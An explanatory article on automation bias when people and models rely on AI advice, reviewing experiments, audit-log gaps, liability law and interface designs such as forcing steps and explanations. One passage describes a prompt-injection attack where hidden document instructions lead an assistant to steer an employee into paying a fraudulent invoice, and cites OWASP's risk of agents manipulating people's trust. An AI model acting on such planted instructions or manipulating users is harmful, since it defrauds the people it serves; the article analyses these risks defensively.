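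What people have to answer for therefore affects how they treat the advice. An engineer whose manager asks only how quickly they closed a ticket has a reason to accept the first plausible command. Expecting to explain why they thought the command was safe would give them a reason to look for an explanation before running it.

Imposing accountability had less effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held airline pilots accountable in a flight simulator and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instructions may not add much. But pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. This second finding came from a post hoc analysis, and it may only show that careful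 pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments.

Two other experiments had similarly conflicting results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid to tell friends from enemies in a simulated battle. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, except when the experimenters held them accountable. But in a hiring experiment that BrainFacts describes, emphasising to users that the final decision was their responsibility did not help.

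The hiring result is the most relevant to companies, because many of them state in a policy document that employees are responsible for anything they accept from an AI tool. Such a policy establishes in advance whom to blame, but it gives people no new way to recognise mistakes and changes little about their daily work unless someone later asks them to explain a decision. This may explain the results, and it is also consistent with the failure of Skitka's "Verify" reminder, but the experiments are too few and too different to prove it.

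Accountability may also affect how much people let an AI do. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), 448 Microsoft developers described what they did and did not want AI to do in their work. The researchers sorted the answers by how much autonomy each developer would accept. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI carry out the work instead of only making suggestions, even if they would still have to approve the result. Developers were more willing to leave decisions to AI when a task was demanding.

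These were preferences about the next few years, not records of behaviour. Of 8,000 developers invited, 1,193 responded, and Choudhuri and colleagues excluded 412 of them because their written answers had no usable content. If the pattern holds in practice, the developers who care most about the outcome will keep the AI as an adviser and carry out each step themselves, so every mistake it makes will be recorded under their names.

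### Why records hide the machine's part

After an incident, investigators usually begin with audit logs, which record who did what on a system and when. When the engineer deleted audit records on an assistant's advice, the server logged the engineer's username, the time and the command. The assistant's answer is in a chat history on another system, if anyone kept it. Only the engineer's explanation connects the two, and an investigator may take it for an excuse.

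Zeltser, a security executive, calls this a blind spot in most companies. He says older kinds of deception leave evidence, such as a phishing email in an inbox or a fraudulent call in phone records, but an AI tool's influence on an employee's decision is rarely recorded alongside the action. If investigators cannot see what the tool recommended, he argues, they will attribute the decision to the employee.

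In December 2025, OWASP (2025), an open-source security community, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the most serious risks from AI agents that drew on more than 100 researchers and practitioners. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives the ninth entry as "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", in which someone exploits people's excessive trust in an agent. According to Zeltser, the entry describes the agent as an untraceable influence that manipulates a person into performing the final, audited action.

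That description fits an attack in which a criminal hides instructions in a document that a company's assistant reads, and the assistant then advises an employee to pay an invoice into a new account. The employee makes the payment, and the bank's records show an authorised person using the correct password. Records can have the same gap when nobody intends harm. Amazon's engineer followed an AI's answer based on an outdated wiki page, and a log of the change would look the same whether the engineer had trusted the AI, read the page or made the mistake alone.

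When an agent acts by itself, the record can be even more misleading, because an agent that uses an employee's permissions may appear in the log under the employee's name. A reader cannot tell whether the employee typed a command, approved it in a prompt or was away when it ran. Giving each agent its own account solves this problem for actions but not for advice, because the person still carries out the advice under their own name.

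Missing records also distort statistics. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* reports a Trellix survey of 600 chief information security officers. Companies that had experienced insider incidents attributed an average of 43% of them to careless or accidental actions by employees and other trusted users, and 28% to AI or autonomous systems. An employee who exposed data by following wrong AI advice would probably count as careless, so the second figure may understate AI's part. Of the officers surveyed, 63% said they could not see well enough how employees use AI tools, and 79% said AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. Trellix sells security products, so it benefits from concern about these problems.

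Recording the AI's answers matters for prevention as well as fairness. Suppose a company records 20 incidents a year as employee error, and eight of them followed wrong answers drawn from the same three outdated pages. A manager who can see those answers will correct the pages and prevent eight incidents, instead of ordering more training for employees who seem careless.

To show this, a record would need the question, the answer, the version of the model, any documents the answer relied on, and a link to the change that followed. For a permission prompt, it would also need exactly what the person saw before clicking. Even a complete record cannot show whether the person read the text, and it may count against them, for example by showing that the answer linked to a page they never opened. Recording everything employees ask an AI is also a form of surveillance. In Trellix's survey, privacy,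 legal and compliance limits on monitoring were the most common barrier to detecting incidents.

The executives have a personal interest in better records, because 69% of them worry about their own liability. A chief security officer who answers for agents that other managers chose and configured may also be in a moral crumple zone.

### Who must pay

Courts can decide who must pay without deciding who deserves the most blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal considered the case of Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a traveller could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, but did not get the reduction because Air Canada did not grant it after travel.

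Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

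Moffatt could have checked the advice with one click, and the claim succeeded even though Moffatt did not. An engineer could not count on the same result. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the person relied on the statement reasonably, and a court may well expect a professional to verify a command before running it, even if it would not expect a bereaved customer to verify what a company says. The ruling also came from a small claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts.

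The case suggests, though, that whether Meta's agent or its engineer was at fault makes little difference to who compensates outsiders. If the exposure had harmed a user, Meta would have been the natural defendant either way. The division of blame between person and machine matters more inside a company, where it affects discipline and careers, and between the company and the supplier of its AI tool. Contracts usually govern the relationship with the supplier, and software suppliers commonly limit their liability when their product is wrong.

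The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these duties cover three of the four conditions for fair blame but do not expressly mention the fourth, time. Awareness alone is also a weak remedy, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong directives after training about automation bias.

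These duties may not apply to most of the tools used in engineering and security work. They start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest and cover only high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure. General coding assistants are not in this category. The Act's introductory text also says that components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, which probably excludes many SOC tools. An agent that helps to run a power grid or a major data centre could still count as high-risk. A breach of the Act can lead to a fine, but the Act does not itself give an injured person a claim for compensation.

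The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of loss.

| Loss caused by defective software | Does the directive cover it? |
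|---|---|
| A person suffers a physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A private individual loses family photographs | Yes, because the data had no professional use |
| A self-employed teacher loses a database of courses | No, because the data had a professional use |
| A company loses its customer database | No, because a company cannot claim |
| An online shop loses sales during an outage | No, because the loss is purely financial |
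| Employees can see users' private data | Not by itself, though data protection law may give a claim |

Most losses from engineering and security incidents are in the lower half of the table. A company whose engineer follows a coding assistant's wrong advice will therefore usually have to rely on its contract with the supplier or bear the loss itself.

Where the directive does apply, the manufacturer's liability depends on whether the person who made the mistake is also the person harmed. If an engineer at a hospital follows defective advice and a patient is injured, the engineer's failure to check the advice does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The patient may also have a claim against the hospital. But if a private user pastes a wrong command into their computer and loses their photographs, a court may reduce or refuse compensation because of the user's own carelessness.

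It is also uncertain whether wrong advice makes an AI product defective. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. The new directive likewise states that information is not a product. A manufacturer could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is only information, while an injured user could reply that the software that generated it is defective.

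## Tests of ways to help people catch wrong advice

Liability rules apply after the damage is done. To prevent damage, a company has to help people catch more wrong advice. Reminding people to be careful has mostly failed, and holding them accountable has had mixed results. Researchers have also tried changing when people see the advice, how the machine explains it and indicates uncertainty, and who else reviews it. Much of the evidence comes from online workers who chose ingredients or solved mazes, so applying it to engineering requires justification.

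### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think when they make a decision, such as having to give their own answer before they see the machine's. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples from those fields.

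In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 online workers. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and what to use instead. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

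Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then change their answer, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
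| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the forcing steps reduced how often people followed it and more than tripled how often they chose correctly. But people without AI did far better on the same questions, so wrong suggestions still did a lot of harm.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people with a forcing step must have done worse when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages suggests they answered about 67% of those questions correctly, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. A forcing step is therefore most useful when following wrong advice would do much more harm than rejecting good advice, such as when the AI recommends running a command that deletes data.

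The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting. The results were also weaker for complete answers, which needed both ingredients to be right. When the AI was wrong, 9% of complete answers were right with a forcing step and 3% without one. The share of people who followed the whole wrong suggestion did not fall significantly.

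*Accepting AI's suggestions is harder when you think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants disliked the forcing steps, though the average ratings show a milder reaction. On a five-point scale, people rated the system as somewhat more complex with a forcing step (2.95 against 2.64), but their wish to use it often was only slightly lower (3.62 against 3.78), which was not a statistically significant difference. The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy demanding thinking, and they were the only group whose complete answers improved significantly.

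Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. A milder approach is to show only part of an explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced over-reliance when 264 people looked for the shortest paths in graphs and 210 others corrected short texts. *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022), a blog post, recommends some caution about claims that small nudges have big effects.

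An engineer could write down a diagnosis before asking the assistant for one, but is unlikely to do so every time. According to Communications of the ACM, professionals in fields such as healthcare may accept this kind of friction, but users doing routine work typically abandon systems that impose it. Many developers have switched off their permission prompts, which suggests that everyday coding is closer to routine work. Buçinca and colleagues propose using the strongest steps only where they are likely to improve the decision a lot. Waiting 30 seconds before each of 200 answers a day would take 100 minutes. Waiting only before the four riskiest would take two minutes, but a person or program would first have to identify them.

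### Explanations that make checking easier

Everyone who saw a suggestion in the food experiment also got an explanation, so explanations alone did not prevent over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely judge each explanation on its content and instead treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent, which can raise trust without raising accuracy.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant and an engineer working alone are each right 80% of the time. The engineer follows 70% of the assistant's answers, whether right or wrong, and works out the rest alone. Fluent explanations then raise the 70% to 90%. Out of 100 questions, the engineer now follows 18 of the assistant's 20 wrong answers instead of 14, so the share of wrong answers caught falls from 30% to 10%. The engineer also follows more of the right answers, which keeps the total at 80 correct, so a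 manager who looks only at the total will not notice the fall.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it, often without being aware of doing so. A simple version of their argument is that a person checks an answer when

e × L > the smaller of k₁ and k₂

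Here *e* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is the loss from following a wrong answer, *k₁* is the effort of solving the problem unaided, and *k₂* is the effort of checking the answer with the explanation. An explanation encourages checking only if *k₂* is clearly smaller than *k₁*. If the problem is easy, *k₁* is already small and the explanation adds little. The explanation also doesn't help if it is as hard to follow as the problem is to solve.

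The team tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

The highlighted route made no reliable difference to over-reliance in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected an improvement in medium ones. Over-reliance did fall in large mazes, which take a long time to solve by hand. A route written as a list of steps ("left, up, right") did no better than a suggestion without an explanation, because participants had to trace every step themselves. In another version, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate of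 over-reliance may well be above zero.

People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when they were paid 50 cents for each maze they got right than when they were paid one cent. This supports the other half of the argument, that people check more when *L* is larger.

Unlike a forcing step, a useful explanation can be something people want. In the last experiment, participants could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the suggestion or accept fewer credits for one with an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for a written one, and about 17 more for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one.

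If an agent suggests a command to an engineer with a full disk, an explanation that the command "safely removes old logs" is like the written route, because the engineer has to work through the command piece by piece to check the claim. A list of the files the command would delete is more like the highlighted route, because the engineer can see at a glance that it includes audit records.

But wrong routes were easy to spot in the mazes because they visibly crossed a wall, whereas a language model's explanation of a wrong command can have no obvious flaw. The list of files should therefore come from running the search, since the model's description of the command may contain the same mistake as the command itself. Mazes also have one right answer and low stakes, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to high-stakes or open-ended tasks.

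### Explanation styles and confidence scores for security analysts

Two studies apply these ideas to SOC analysts' screens. One tested people, only half of whom were analysts, and the other simulated its participants.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives.

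| Explanation | Correct | Time per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

With the third kind of explanation, analysts saw, for example, that the alert would have a lower priority if its source address were not on a list of known threats. Some had sliders for trying other values. This kind took the most time and effort, and participants did significantly better with it than with a confidence bar or a written reason alone. The small difference in accuracy between the last two rows was not statistically significant.

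These results do not show that any of the explanations helped people catch wrong advice. Nobody worked without an explanation, and Rajhans does not report how often the AI was wrong or how people did on the alerts it got wrong. If the AI was usually right, an explanation that merely persuaded people to follow it would also have improved their accuracy. The trust scores are compatible with this, since they were highest for the combined version (77.9 out of 100) and lowest for the confidence bar (54.2). Rajhans calls this measure "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a higher score means more trust, whether or not the AI deserved it.

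Participants also changed their first judgement most often with the combined version (23% of the time, against 12% with the confidence bar). Rajhans takes this as a sign that they were reconsidering their trust, but people can also switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Because the study had 24 participants, Rajhans treats its design advice as preliminary. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, which is consistent with the other experiments.

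*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* is about how to present a confidence score when missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm. An alert with a 15% chance of being an attack sounds safe to close. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, however, an analyst should investigate whenever the probability is above

1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

The 20% threshold in Bono's phishing trial follows from the same formula. The proposed interface would correct the model's probabilities to match how often attacks occur, mark uncertain alerts, and recommend investigating any alert above the threshold.

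The study's "analysts" are fixed rules applied to a public set of network records. One rule is to investigate an alert if its raw score is at least 50%. Another, meant to represent people who trust confidence scores too much, requires at least 70%. Compared with the 50% rule, the proposed rule reduced missed attacks from 23,693 to 2,286 with the simpler of the two detection models, but raised false alarms from 12,959 to 20,396. With the other model, it reduced missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 and raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007.

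These figures show how much the choice of threshold matters, but a program could apply the threshold without an analyst. The planned experiment with 40 students and practitioners has no reported results, so we don't know whether people would follow the recommendation. In a real SOC, thousands of extra false alarms could also tire analysts so much that they miss attacks among the alerts they investigate.

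### Doubt in the answer itself

An assistant could also help people by saying when it is unsure. Buçinca and colleagues tested a simple version of this in the food experiment. One group saw "The AI is X% confident in its suggestion" beside the explanation whenever the simulated AI was uncertain. They found no significant difference between this group and the one that saw only the explanation. In the security study by Rajhans, participants did worst with a confidence bar alone, and 42% of them said they looked at it but rarely inspected the details.

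A confidence percentage may help people decide which answers to check, but not what to look for. In the earlier formula *c* = *a* × *j*, it can increase *j*, the share of recognisable mistakes that people check, but does little to increase *a*, the share of mistakes they could recognise by checking. The percentage can also be wrong for the same reason as the answer. An assistant that relies on an outdated wiki page may give a high percentage because the page is clear and nothing else the assistant has read contradicts it.

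More specific doubts could be more useful. Rajhans recommends messages that point out a blind spot, such as "Training data did not include this device type", though the experiment did not test them separately. The same approach can be applied to configuration advice. Suppose an engineer asks how to let the finance team read a folder of payroll reports, and an assistant answers from an old wiki page:

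> Give the `reports` group access by running `setfacl -R -m g:reports:rX /srv/payroll`.

The command is valid, but since somebody wrote the page, the company has added all its contractors to the `reports` group. The engineer would therefore expose the payroll data to them. The assistant could instead write:

> The wiki page "Shared folders", last edited in May 2023, recommends giving the `reports` group access, which assumes that only the finance team is in the group. You can check with `getent group reports`, which lists the accounts added to the group and changes nothing. If it lists anyone outside the finance team, the change should not go ahead. Otherwise, you can save the current permissions with `getfacl -Rp /srv/payroll > before.acl` and then grant access with `setfacl -R -m g:reports:rX /srv/payroll`. You can undo the change with `setfacl --restore=before.acl`.

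This rewrite is an illustration and has not been tested. Its most promising part is the harmless test, which lowers *k₂*, the effort of checking, because the engineer can compare a list of names with the finance team in a few seconds. The test also lets someone who knows the finance team recognise the mistake, even if they have never heard of the change to the group. The date gives the engineer a reason to run the test. Restoring the permissions limits how long the exposure lasts, but a contractor may already have read someone's salary.

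The assistant only has to identify that its advice depends on who is in the group. This is easier than detecting that the group has changed, but the assistant can still fail to do it, for example by listing three harmless assumptions and omitting the one that is false.

The longer answer also takes longer to read. If every answer came with a date, an assumption and a test, engineers might skip all three, as Skitka's students ignored the word "Verify". An experiment could check this by giving engineers both versions of the same wrong advice and counting how many run the test and how many make the change. It should also include correct advice, to measure how much time the extra checks take and how often they lead engineers to reject a correct answer.

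### A second model as reviewer

A company could have another language model review the advice instead of relying on people to run these checks. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, so a reviewing model can be useful, but it can also over-rely on what it reads.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied language models that look for security flaws with the help of a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. They took pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a known flaw and one repaired, and asked models whether each was vulnerable. The models also received notes from the tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. The falsified notes were either false assurances that a flawed function had a safety check it lacked, or false alarms that a repaired function lacked a check it had. The models could refute either kind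 by reading the function.

The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of 83 flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations in the study. They increased the share of repaired functions that deepseek-chat correctly judged safe from 67% to 79%.

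The models' answers suggest why. They usually responded to a false alarm by going to the line, finding the check and rejecting the note, but they more often repeated a false assurance as fact and moved on. By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. People behaved similarly in Bono's trial, where analysts missed many more attacks if the agent had told them the email was safe.

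When the researchers asked deepseek-chat only to check the tool's claims, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It was therefore about equally able to recognise the two kinds of mistake (*a*), and the main difference was how often it checked (*j*). False assurances may still be somewhat harder to refute, because the model has to establish that a check is missing from the code. In 57 pairs of functions, it refuted every false alarm for 48 of the repaired functions, but every false assurance for only 36 of the flawed ones.

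The attempts to fix this resemble the experiments with people.

| Change | Accuracy of deepseek-chat under false assurances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify | 64% to 82% in the first test | Only 38% to 45% on new functions, not significant |
| Show the line of code that each note cites | No effect in the first test | The model did not use the contradiction |
| Judge the code before seeing the notes | About 5 points higher in development tests | Little protection |
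| Check the notes in a separate step and show which ones the code contradicts | 54% to 66% on new functions | Significant (p = 0.002) |

Separate checking left deepseek-chat's accuracy with true notes unchanged, but it doubled the number of calls to the model. For qwen-plus, accuracy under false assurances rose by only six points, and recognition of flawed functions with true notes fell by about five points. Neither change was significant. Separate checking is therefore the most promising of these changes, but it did not clearly work for both models. The instruction in the first row looked very effective on one set of functions but mostly failed on the next, so testing a prompt on a single set can be misleading.

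The size of the problem also varies. One model, kimi-k2.6, labelled most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes. The false assurances were artificial, so the study does not show how often real tools produce them. All the models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, and most ran with their built-in reasoning mode switched off. Liu and Gao still sensibly conclude that a tool's guarantees need checking before a model relies on them.

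For the payroll folder, a second model should therefore not accept the first model's statement that only the finance team is in the group. If it reads only the wiki page and the proposed command, it may well approve the change. With the output of `getent group reports` and a current list of the finance team's members, it could check whether the accounts in the group match the team.
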